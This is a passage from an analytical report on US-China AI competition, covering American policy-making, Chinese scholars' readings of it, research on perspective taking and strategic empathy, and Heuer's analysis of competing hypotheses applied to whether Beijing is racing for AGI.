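- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies think about the worst case, so they may want to restrict a technology even when it is very profitable.
- The Commerce Department has to weigh security against the markets American companies would lose.
- The Treasury asks whether American money is helping China develop sensitive technology, and whether sanctions would also harm ordinary business.
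- The State Department has to persuade allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to go along with the controls.

Cai finds that Republicans and Democrats both regard China as America's main rival in AI but disagree about what the country should sacrifice to win. Republicans fear that early regulation would let China take the lead. Democrats worry more about lost jobs, discrimination and the power of large companies, and they think a public backlash could eventually damage American AI.

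A president cannot settle these disputes with an order. Congress controls spending and writes the laws, courts can strike down executive orders, and an order cannot repeal a state law. Congress did not pass a ban on state AI laws in 2025, so in December Trump issued an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), calling for a national framework. He argued in it that leadership in AI would bring America "dominance across many domains". States have continued to set their own AI policies.

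The renaming shows these limits on a small scale. Trump has said that people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" are "the enemy", but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near actual superintelligence. Federal agencies mostly comply, but Giella found a State Department page that describes a project as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. A foreign analyst might reasonably wonder how closely agencies follow the president's more difficult instructions.

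American policy also changes quickly. Tech Policy Press' *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* begins in January 2025, when Trump scrapped Biden's AI rules almost as soon as he took office. The government later reversed itself on selling the H20 and H200 to China.

Sun Chenghao, who studies the United States at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks Trump's strategy papers are useful but incomplete guides to what he will do. In Isobel Li's interview *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, he gives the example of the National Security Strategy of November 2025. The strategy described the days when the Middle East dominated American foreign policy as "thankfully over", but the war in Iran then drew American attention back there.

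### How Chinese scholars describe American policy

Cai gave the fullest of these Chinese accounts in an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, a privately owned news site with a nationalist outlook. Fudan is a state university, and all Chinese publications have to consider the censors. Cai divides American policy into three stages.

| Stage | What Washington tried to control | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
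| Trump's first term | Which Chinese companies could get American technology | The Entity List, a blacklist for exports; investment screening; export licences |
| Biden | The steps by which China builds frontier AI | Controls on chips, chip-making equipment, software and memory |
| Trump's second term | Whose AI the rest of the world adopts | Exports of American chips, models and standards |

Cai's stages, including the shift from denying chips toward winning markets, agree well with what American officials have published. They are a little tidier than the history, because Trump's second administration has used all the tools in the table at once. Cai does note that this administration leaves more to the president's discretion and is more willing to make deals.

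Cai also thinks the American and Chinese approaches to AI are converging, as America builds power grids and puts AI into factories while China works on chips and basic research. Cai rejects the common idea that America cares only about the most advanced models and China only about using AI. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, but Cai notes that this figure excludes Chinese state funds.

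Cai is less convincing on what Washington fears. Cai thinks Americans most fear that further restrictions would stop Chinese companies from chasing closed American models and start a contest over open models used around the world. Cai cites no American official who fears this most, and the result would also suit China. Still, Cai does not claim that American pressure automatically makes China stronger, arguing that it raises costs at first, encourages Chinese substitutes later, and could make the gap permanent if companies merely duplicate one another's work.

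Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, objects to the idea of a race altogether and gives three reasons in *Beyond the AI Race*. AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders. People who think they are racing put speed before safety. The idea of a race also makes each country more likely to treat the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao adds a danger specific to AI: a malfunction could look like a deliberate attack, and officials might have very little time to work out which it was.

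Only Xiao's point about supply chains addresses whether there is a race, and it is the weakest, since companies can share suppliers and still compete fiercely. Xiao's other arguments are about the harm done by the idea of a race, and would apply even if the race were real. Unlike many Chinese commentators, Xiao does not blame one side. The essay is in English, so Xiao probably wrote it for foreign readers. Xiao proposes small steps to build trust, such as talks about terminology and joint exercises on AI accidents.

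Jiang Yuhao, writing in the Chinese policy journal *Cultural Aspect*, thinks that the Americans have given a grand new name to an industry with serious economic problems. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises three paradoxes in Jiang's article:

- In the productivity paradox, companies spend enormous sums on AI, but the gains stay with software developers and data-centre operators while other industries stagnate.
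- Polanyi's paradox takes its name from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can put into words. Jiang argues that AI can do only tasks that someone can spell out, such as editing documents or summarising meetings, and cannot learn the unwritten skills of factory work.
- In the innovation paradox, a few large companies control research and steer it towards replacing and monitoring workers instead of helping them.

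Jiang recommends open-source models, public computing facilities and tools designed around workers, and holds up China's AI Plus programme as an example.

Jiang's use of Polanyi's paradox is out of date for office work, since AI already does a good deal of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is more persuasive about physical work, which is still hard for robots. Productivity gains have been slow, but this does not show that the American approach has failed if Jeffrey Ding is right that general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity. China also has trouble getting AI into ordinary businesses. Jiang's criticism of large technology companies also draws on a Western source, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who teaches in the United States.

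### What 140 Chinese articles say about military AI

These scholars were writing for the public, and two of them partly for foreigners. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study in Lancaster University's research archive, looks at what Chinese specialists write mainly for one another. It covers every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title. The 140 articles were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

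The study combines a reading of every article with a computer count of the most common words and of the words that appear next to "USA". It does not describe a coding scheme, a set of fixed categories for sorting the articles that would let another researcher repeat the work. The counts are therefore easier to check than the conclusions about what the writers felt.

Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and the writers named it more often than all other countries combined. They used it as a benchmark for China's progress and as a model to copy. The earliest article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015. Interest then grew quickly after three events:

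- In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese writers understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia.
- In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential.
- Later that year the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that America was making AI a national strategy. China's State Council released its own plan in July 2017.

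The writers mostly wanted to catch up with America, and some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia. Meanwhile, Americans worried that they had already lost. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said China had won the AI battle.

At least one influential officer believed that a lead in AI could be permanent. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, a co-author of the AlphaGo article, wrote in 2016 that China could gradually catch up in machinery and information networks. But he thought that with intelligent systems, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might be over too soon. His argument resembles American ones about a decisive advantage, though he meant military AI, not superintelligence. A few writers were more cautious, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could bring the armed forces "inefficiency, confusion,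 and disorder".

The sample leaves out articles on drones or autonomous weapons if their titles lacked either word, and it leaves out anything secret. The articles stop in 2022, so they barely cover ChatGPT or the chip controls. Many of the writers also worked for institutions that would benefit from a bigger budget for military AI, and stressing America's lead helps make the case for one. American defence contractors have likewise pointed to China to argue for bigger budgets.

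The study ends with the hopeful argument that if Chinese strategists pay so much attention to America, responsible American rules, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, could influence them too. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly about Chinese writers studying American weapons, plans and concepts. A country that thinks it is behind has more reason to copy a rival's strengths than its restraint. American influence can also discourage restraint, since Chinese strategists who follow American policy this closely will have noticed that the White House announced a race for "Super Intelligence".

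### Is the American safety debate really about containing China?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down for safety, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, answered that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they built, but also wanted the United States to stay ahead.

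The *Global Times*, owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, said the two camps wanted the same thing. The article came out around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and Russia's state-run Sputnik republished it as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the paper that officials wanted to preserve American hegemony and that companies were using talk of a slowdown to put pressure on China. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

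This reading is partly true. Washington did aim its chip controls at China to limit what Chinese AI could do. In the same letter, Amodei asked companies to slow down and called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If American labs slowed together while Chinese labs ran short of chips, America would keep its lead, and a Chinese official could dislike that result whatever Amodei's motives were.

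But the American safety debate has its own domestic causes. Cai describes Americans' attitude to AI as "use, anxiety and distrust", because they are adopting it quickly while worrying about jobs, privacy and who is responsible when it goes wrong. People who protest against data centres usually worry about electricity bills, water and noise. In Utah, somebody linked local opponents of a data centre to China and later conceded there was no evidence. Cai concludes that talk of national security hid a local conflict of interests.

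Some American proposals would also hurt America's position. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. American companies have the best models and would have the most to lose from a pause, so someone whose main aim was to contain China would be unlikely to propose one. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down. This suggests that he wants chip controls partly to make a slowdown possible, although they would also benefit his company.

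The commentators' theory is also hard to disprove. If calls to slow down and refusals to slow down both count as containment, almost any American policy would confirm it. Team B made the same mistake about the Soviet Union. Ma's best observation was that "no company will actually slow down" because they all want the others to slow down while they keep running. That describes the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic at least as well as it describes a plan against China.

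The chip controls are a form of containment, at least in AI. The safety debate is not containment, although some of its proposals would have a similar effect.

### Where Chinese analysts may be mirror-imaging

In the same article, Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under China's commerce ministry, said that Americans always assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others", and so expect any country that gets ahead to push them down. This may be true of some Americans, but the fear also has some basis, because China does have ways to put pressure on the United States. Cai, for example, lists China's strength in processing rare earths and other minerals as a possible constraint on American AI.

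Chinese commentators may make a similar mistake when they treat American companies and officials as parts of one plan. Anthropic and Nvidia openly lobby for opposite policies on chips. Someone used to China might assume that such a quarrel was superficial, because a Chinese company that publicly fought the leadership's AI policy would be taking a serious risk. Even in China, though, treating companies and the state as one would exaggerate the state's control.

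The evidence that this is mirror-imaging is only circumstantial. Neither Ma nor Li Yong mentions China's own system. They could have reached the same conclusion from a Marxist view of capitalism, in which the state serves big business, or written what a party newspaper's editors wanted. Some American behaviour also supports their conclusion. Six technology executives signed the document that Trump posted to announce the renaming, and the Commerce Department did make Anthropic withdraw its models.

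Chinese readers could also take American documents too seriously. An analyst used to how Chinese officials study the leadership's plans might treat the AI Action Plan as instructions that the whole country will follow, or "Super Intelligence" as the announcement of a new national goal. We don't know that anyone in Beijing has made this mistake. Jiang treated the new name as a change of label, and Sun warns against reading Trump's strategy papers as a rigid guide.

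Cai thinks Washington could shut out Chinese models without announcing a ban, by using government purchasing rules, security warnings and the threat of legal liability to make them too risky for American companies. Beijing uses similar indirect methods to favour Chinese chips, but Cai need not be projecting Chinese policy onto the United States. There is good American evidence for the prediction, since Washington has already used the Entity List against Huawei.

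Cai describes an America of competing agencies, parties and companies, and Sun describes a president whose instincts can override his written strategy. The *Global Times* describes a country with a single purpose. Briefings to China's leaders are secret, so we don't know which of these descriptions reaches them.

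## How can one side work out how the other reasons?

An American official who wants to know how China's leaders reason about AI can imagine being in Xi Jinping's position, which psychologists call perspective taking. The official can also look for evidence of what Xi and his advisers believe, which is called perspective seeking. Experiments give more support to perspective seeking, although advice to "think like your enemy" usually means perspective taking.

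### What is strategic empathy?

Strategic empathy means working out how a rival sees its situation, without necessarily sympathising. The idea is older than the term, and *Decoding the Adversary* (Hinck and Cullen, 2024) traces it to Ralph White, a psychologist at the US Information Agency. In writings on Vietnam, the Soviet Union and Iraq between 1966 and 1991, White called for "realistic empathy", meaning an understanding of what opponents think and feel. He thought this was possible even in conflicts too bitter for sympathy. Psychologists are still working on his idea, and the International Society of Political Psychology (ISPP, 2025) has asked for new research on it. One difficulty is that the "other side" may be a single leader, a group or a whole country.

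The historian Zachary Shore popularized the newer term, strategic empathy, in *A Sense of the Enemy* (2014). He uses it to mean the skill of working out what drives and constrains an opponent. He advises paying most attention to "pattern breaks", moments when something disrupts the routine and the opponent has to make a revealing choice. Beijing faced such a choice when Washington offered to sell it better Nvidia chips, and it decided to limit imports.

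H. R. McMaster, a retired general who was Donald Trump's national security adviser in 2017 and 2018, borrowed the term from Shore. He contrasts it with "strategic narcissism", the habit of assuming that events abroad depend mainly on what the United States does. An official with this habit might explain all of China's AI policy as a reaction to American chip controls and forget that Beijing had its own plans before the controls began.

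Hinck and Cullen, who work for the US Air Force, add influence to the definition, because they see shaping a rival's behaviour as the purpose of understanding it. Their example is the Carter administration's talks with China. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, spoke about the Soviet Union in measured terms and made little progress. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, called the Soviet Union a threat to global security, shared American intelligence on its missiles, and did much better. Both men knew that Beijing feared Moscow, but only Brzezinski spoke in a way that suited his audience. However, he also gave China valuable intelligence, so it is hard to tell how much of his success came from empathy.

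Including influence in the definition has a drawback: an official who studies Beijing to change its behaviour may stop as soon as they find a useful pressure point. Hinck and Cullen do something similar when they treat "China's dangerous attempts to remake the international order" as a fact. They examine a speech by Vladimir Putin in some detail, but do not examine a Chinese speech in the same way.

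People also disagree about where empathy ends and sympathy begins. An American can understand why Chinese officials fear losing access to chips and still support the export controls. But people sometimes dismiss an unwelcome explanation as sympathy for the enemy. Hinck and Cullen make this charge against a well-known 2014 article that blamed the West for the crisis in Ukraine, though they accept that its analysis of Russian interests had some merit. The article could have explained Russian fears correctly and still been wrong to blame the West.

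Understanding a rival is also different from predicting it. Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba make sense in hindsight, but another leader with the same fears might have chosen something less risky. Even without understanding the Chinese government, anyone can forecast that it will adopt another Five-Year Plan in 2031, because it has adopted them regularly for decades.

### Does imagining a rival's view reduce hostility?

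Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published the most relevant experiment in 2024. They studied the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In 2016 they gave members of the public in the United States and China scenarios about military tension in the South China Sea and near Hawaii. They asked some participants to consider how the other country saw the situation before choosing a response.

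The American and Chinese publics each thought their own country's actions were defensive and the other's offensive. Chinese respondents took a much darker view of American intentions than Americans did of Chinese ones, as Abbe recounts in her August 2026 monograph for the US Army War College. Taking the other side's perspective made Americans more willing to answer a Chinese step back with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after an American step back, because they saw it as a sign of weakness. Kertzer and his colleagues concluded that scholars had overstated how much empathy calms such disputes.

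The experiment measured what people wanted to do, not how well they understood the other country. Someone who imagines a rival's view and decides that the rival is hostile may be right. In Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Van Jackson questions whether either country's intentions really are defensive. The results therefore show that perspective taking can fail to calm people, but not that it made anyone less accurate.

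Later work also found hostile perceptions hard to change. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that might make a rival seem less threatening:

- the difference between offensive and defensive weapons
- trade between the two countries
- the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons
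- the way each country's fears feed the other's

None of these reduced the sense of threat much. The last is close to a perspective-taking exercise, so its failure supports the 2016 result.

Other findings are more hopeful. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* (2023), Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans to judge a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons, after having some of them consider the view of a Chinese or Indian leader. Hinck and Cullen report that such prompts can increase support for cooperation, though the effect varied between groups. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint, reused data from surveys and experiments in both countries and found that perspective taking reduced support for escalation. It is weak evidence against Kertzer's result because it had not been peer reviewed when it appeared and its abstract does not say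 whose data it used.

Baker (2019), in *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*, interviewed former American officials and argued that their growing empathy for Iran helped reduce tension between the two countries. They may have done better than survey respondents because diplomats who talk to their counterparts for months don't have to rely on imagination alone to understand them. But the officials also have an obvious reason to think that their own understanding made the difference.

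### Perspective taking in competition

Laboratory studies suggest why considering the other side's views can have opposite effects. In a 2006 paper, Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman reported four experiments on what they called reactive egoism. In one, participants represented groups that shared a limited stock of fish. Those who considered the other groups' views said it would be fair to take less, but then took more. Thinking about the other groups had made them expect selfishness, so they acted selfishly first to protect themselves.

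Jason Pierce and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013. Perspective taking made people who were cooperating more helpful, but it made competitors more ruthless and more willing to lie. In *From Glue to Gasoline*, they call it a "relational amplifier" for this reason. Chinese students behaved similarly in a later study from Zhejiang province. After taking a partner's perspective, they sent the partner more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive.

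Adam Galinsky and colleagues found clearer benefits in three negotiation studies published in 2008. In one, pairs bargained over a petrol station whose owner wanted more than the buyer could pay. They could agree only if they discovered something else to trade, such as a future job for the owner. When the researchers told buyers to imagine what the owner was thinking, 76 per cent of pairs reached a deal, compared with 39 per cent when buyers got no such instruction. When buyers tried to imagine the owner's feelings instead, 54 per cent of pairs reached a deal.

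These results can be reconciled because the situations differed. Galinsky's negotiators could reach a good deal if they found out what the other person needed, and they could ask questions. The people sharing fish had no hidden deal to discover and a clear reason to fear being exploited. Washington and Beijing are in both positions. They may share an interest in preventing AI accidents, where perspective taking could help, but they have opposing interests over chips. Abbe also cites a review of many such studies, which found that perspective taking usually helps the person who does it and brings joint gains only when both people see the task as collaborative.

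### Does it make people more accurate?

In 25 experiments published in 2018 as *Perspective Mistaking*, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley tested whether telling people to adopt another person's perspective helps them judge that person more accurately. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting a spouse's opinions. Perspective taking did not consistently improve accuracy, although most people expected it to. If anything, it reduced accuracy slightly, and participants sometimes became more confident.

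Perspective taking made people rely less on their own opinions, but what they used instead, such as a stereotype, was no more accurate. So an American who stops assuming that Xi thinks like a Californian executive won't necessarily understand him better, and may just start relying on a stereotype of Communists or Confucians. In the last experiment, accuracy improved for participants who talked to the other person about the questions beforehand.

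Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested whether people understand why others feel threatened. In an experiment with 839 Americans, half rated how much climate change or illegal immigration threatened them with each of nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or loss of money. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people gave or might plausibly have given. She then compared the guesses with 500 sets of random ones.

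People guessing about those who were worried by an issue beat chance only if they also thought the issue was dangerous. The others did worse than chance at guessing within the range, but their misses were closer than random ones, so they were trying but had the wrong picture of worried people. Sharing a political party did not explain the result, and thinking about people's emotions first did not help. The participants were Americans guessing about other Americans, and nobody was trying to deceive them. If the finding carries over to AI, an analyst who dismisses AGI would struggle to understand officials in either capital who fear it, and an analyst who fears it might misread officials who do not. A team with both kinds of analyst would have a better chance of understanding both kinds of official.

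### Abbe's case for perspective seeking

Abbe draws on much of this research to argue that competition makes understanding a rival both more important and harder. She thinks Americans tend to assume others see things as they do, while Chinese observers are better at taking another's perspective but start with a more hostile picture of the United States. She recommends perspective seeking, in which officials look for information about a rival's motives, test their assumptions against it, and stop to consider evidence that does not fit.

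One of her tools is the "four ways of seeing", an exercise from a course in thinking like an adversary that the US Army taught until 2020. The table applies it to AI, using public positions taken by officials and state media in each country.

| | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **How it sees itself** | An inventor defending its lead and offering trusted technology to allies | A developing country that shares AI as an "international public good" |
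| **How the other sees it** | A hegemon using chip controls to hold China back | A rival trying to overtake America and set the world's standards |

This is the "mirror image" that Bronfenbrenner noticed during the Cold War. But perspective taking is only as good as the evidence behind it. An American who only imagines China's views is still taking its perspective, and will probably feel more certain afterwards.

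Abbe explains American egocentrism using psychology that compares East and West, and this is the weakest part of her argument. In an important 2007 study by Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar, a participant sat across a grid of objects from a "director", who gave instructions to move them. The participant could see some objects that the director could not, and had to ignore them. Of the American students, 65 per cent moved the wrong object or asked for clarification at least once, and Americans failed to allow fully for the director's view in 24 per cent of trials. Only one Chinese student made such an error, and only once.

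The difference is large, but each group had only about 20 students. In 2019, another team gave a similar task to British and Taiwanese adults, and both groups showed similar biases. A 2024 study by Anjie Cao and colleagues compared Americans and Chinese on 12 tasks, some of which had shown cultural differences before, and found very few differences. Abbe reports these results fairly and warns that journals prefer to publish studies that find differences. She still concludes that Chinese observers may have a slight advantage, which is more than the mixed evidence supports.

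Some of her evidence points to the opposite American error, stereotyping Chinese people instead of projecting onto them. Shira Mor and colleagues found that British and American students exaggerated how much Chinese students valued the group over the individual. A little projection made American adults more accurate, when they thought about what they had in common with a Chinese student.

It is also hard to generalize from an experiment with a grid of objects to the Politburo. Participants in the laboratory can see everything they need to know, while a foreign analyst has to work with missing and misleading information. Abbe acknowledges that most of this research ignores incentives and institutions. She suggests that "holistic thinking" probably helps China's armed forces combine their branches and technologies, but notes that the United States spent a decade pursuing the same kind of integration,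 so culture cannot be the whole explanation.

Kertzer's other work makes it somewhat easier to generalise from students to leaders. He analysed 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. But Politburo members would be hard to recruit for such a study, so we don't know how well the finding applies to them.

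The security dilemma experiment is also ten years old, so its results may be out of date. Abbe suggests that Americans may now be as ready to escalate as the Chinese respondents were in 2016, because American opinion of China has worsened since then. But in the surveys she cites, the share of Americans who view China favourably rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026.

Abbe's main recommendation is more language training, more study abroad, and more officials who grew up with two cultures. This recommendation does not depend on any of the cultural claims. Eyal's participants could not reliably read even their spouses' minds by trying harder to imagine their thoughts, so Americans would need better information about China even if people in both countries thought identically. The US government has been cutting some of its sources of such knowledge. The CIA, for example, stopped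 updating its World Factbook in February 2026.

Governments can also volunteer information. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because he believed Beijing feared an imminent American attack. He told Li that none was coming. But rival governments often have reasons to lie, so each side has to compare what the other's officials say with what they do, especially when their actions require a sacrifice.

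### Reading Chinese sources by their authority

Most outsiders cannot telephone a Chinese general, but they can read what China publishes. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, grades sources by how directly they speak for the leadership:

- Authoritative sources speak for the party or the government. They include State Council plans, foreign ministry statements and Xi's published speeches.
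- Quasi-authoritative sources reflect an official body's views less formally. *People's Daily*, for instance, publishes commentaries on foreign affairs under the collective pen name Zhong Sheng (钟声).
- Non-authoritative sources include most scholars, company executives and newspaper commentators, even when they work for state institutions.

By this standard, AI Plus counts for much more than a professor's article about AGI. The *Qiushi* article that warned about AI escaping human control is harder to judge, because its importance depends partly on whether the byline "Qing Yuan" stands for one person or a group writing for some part of the party.

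A reader should then check the original Chinese, because the interpretation can depend on one word, as in the dispute over whether 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". Comparing a document with earlier ones on the same subject also helps, because Party writers use set phrases, called *tifa* (提法), that they do not change casually. A new phrase in a national plan may therefore mark a change in policy, while the same phrase in a city's notice may only show that local officials want funding.

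In Hinck and Cullen's method, an analyst first identifies the story a leader is telling, including who acts, by what means and for what motive. The analyst then asks what purpose the story serves, and consults regional experts about anything that seems absurd, before comparing it with their own country's aims. In Premier Li Qiang's warning about an "exclusive game", for instance, China is the country willing to share AI. Li may believe this, and the story could also win China customers and allies. The analyst does not have to choose between these explanations straight away.

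Grading a source shows how firmly the leadership backs a statement, but not whether the statement is sincere. Even someone who reads official documents well can mistake a slogan for a plan. Budgets, purchases and refusals are useful checks because each requires a government to give something up.

### Checking assumptions and red teams

Analysts can also examine their own reasoning, most simply by writing down the assumptions behind a judgement and asking what would follow if each were false. For a forecast that China will race for AGI, the list would include the assumptions about goals, beliefs and decisions that mirror-imaging tends to get wrong. Listing them makes it easier to notice which ones have no evidence.

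Abbe recommends questioning assumptions about hostile intent too. In 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington blamed outdated maps, but Chinese leaders and the Chinese public found an innocent explanation implausible, and the episode damaged American credibility in China for years. Abbe wants planners to ask, "What if no hostile intent was present?" They may still decide that the act was hostile, but only after considering the alternative. She also suggests a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why.

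A red team is a group assigned to think like the adversary or to attack the prevailing view. It can make disagreement respectable, but its members are still only imagining how the adversary thinks unless they have good information about it. Team B, the outside group that reassessed Soviet aims in 1976, shows the risk of choosing members who already agree with one another.

Working in a group does not remove bias by itself. In three large experiments, Kertzer and his colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that encourage aggressive choices. More diverse groups did no better. In another study, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. As a precaution, members can write down their own judgements before they meet, so that the first speaker does not set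 everyone's opinion. Abbe adds that leaders should rotate the job of dissenting, because colleagues soon learn to ignore someone who always does it.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who warned about mirror-imaging, developed a more formal method, which he called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts often pick the explanation that seems most likely and look for evidence to support it. Heuer wanted them to compare several explanations at once and concentrate on evidence against each. His method has eight steps, which come down to this:

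1. List the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who disagree.
2. List the important evidence, including things one would expect to see but has not.
3. Draw a matrix and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, and reconsider the wording of the hypotheses.
5. Prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
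6. Check whether the result depends on one or two items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and say what future events would change the conclusion.

The most important idea is diagnostic value, which is how well evidence distinguishes between hypotheses. Heuer's example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

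For AI, the hypotheses might be as follows:

- Racing: Beijing is trying to build AGI before the United States and will sacrifice other goals to do it.
- Diffusion: Beijing wants to spread AI through the economy and does not treat AGI as a national goal.
- Hedging: Beijing puts diffusion first but supports enough work on AGI to be able to change course.

| Evidence | Racing | Diffusion | Hedging |
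|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs use AI to automate their own research | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| AI Plus never mentions AGI | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The Five-Year Plan calls for exploring paths to AGI, with no date or budget | Somewhat against | Somewhat against | Fits |
| China's AI chips are scattered among many sites | Somewhat against | Fits | Fits |
| Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 | Strongly against | Fits | Fits |

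The first two items don't help show whether China is racing. AI Plus doesn't mention AGI, but a government that was racing could also run a separate adoption programme that left AGI out. The import limits are the most useful evidence because they are the hardest to reconcile with a race. The scattering of chips is weaker evidence against a race because local officials caused much of it.

The sentence in the Five-Year Plan is the only evidence that favors hedging over diffusion. Planners with no interest in AGI would have had little reason to write it, and planners in a race would probably have added a deadline or funding. If 通用人工智能 meant only "general-purpose AI" in that sentence, rather than AGI, diffusion would fit the evidence as well as hedging does, but the case that China isn't racing would hardly change.

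The arithmetic behind diagnostic value comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs. For two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence E:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

P(E | H₁) is the probability of seeing the evidence if H₁ is true. Suppose, for illustration, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing would limit chip imports if it were racing and a 40 per cent chance if it were hedging. If Beijing limits imports, the odds in favour of hedging are multiplied by four, because that evidence is four times as likely under hedging. Someone who began with even odds would now favour hedging by four to one, but someone who began four to one in favour of racing would only have reached even odds. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about China because they started with different odds. Evidence that is equally likely under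 both hypotheses should not change anyone's mind.

Hedging comes out best in the matrix, but the comparison is unfair because almost any mixture of evidence fits hedging, and Heuer's method favors hypotheses that are hard to contradict. To make the comparison fairer, an analyst should decide in advance what would count against hedging. For example, Beijing could close its AGI institutes or, at the other extreme, give its best chips to one or two labs and order them to put building AGI ahead of everything else.

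### Does Heuer's method work?

Many intelligence agencies teach analysis of competing hypotheses, but few researchers have tested it, and their results are unimpressive. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked working analysts to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses in a problem with a known answer. One group had recently trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses and used that method, while the other had no such training and could work as they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones were slightly more accurate overall. In 2019 Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel studied the written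 work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

Such tests use short, artificial problems, so the method could still help with a question as large as China's aims. It at least forces analysts to show their reasoning, so a reader can dispute a particular cell in the matrix above. But filling in a matrix is no reason to be more confident in the answer.

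Mandel's team got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. An agency could do the same with the three hypotheses about Beijing by asking analysts for their estimates separately. However, averaging removes mistakes that point in different directions, not those that come from a shared assumption. If the analysts were all Americans who assumed that any great power would want AGI first, their average would contain the same mistake, so the agency would also need to ask people who know China in other ways.

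## Can believing in a race create one?

A country that wrongly thinks its rival is racing may speed up, and the rival may then speed up too. Something like this has already happened with chips, where American controls pushed China towards self-reliance and contributed to the cycle of restrictions that Liu and Widder describe. There is much less evidence that American talk of a race has made Beijing race for AGI.

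States can get into such contests even if they only want to be safe. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. The British saw Germany's new fleet as an offensive weapon and often forgot how threatening their own looked to Germany. AI has the same problem, since a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

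### Fearful rivals and ambitious ones

Jervis also developed two models of how governments misjudge each other. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid. Threats and new weapons frighten it further, so it arms itself, and each side takes the other's response as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious, takes restraint for weakness and demands more. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that a policy that works on one kind of rival can make matters worse with the other. A government therefore has to know which kind it faces, but the rival's weapons may look the same in either case.

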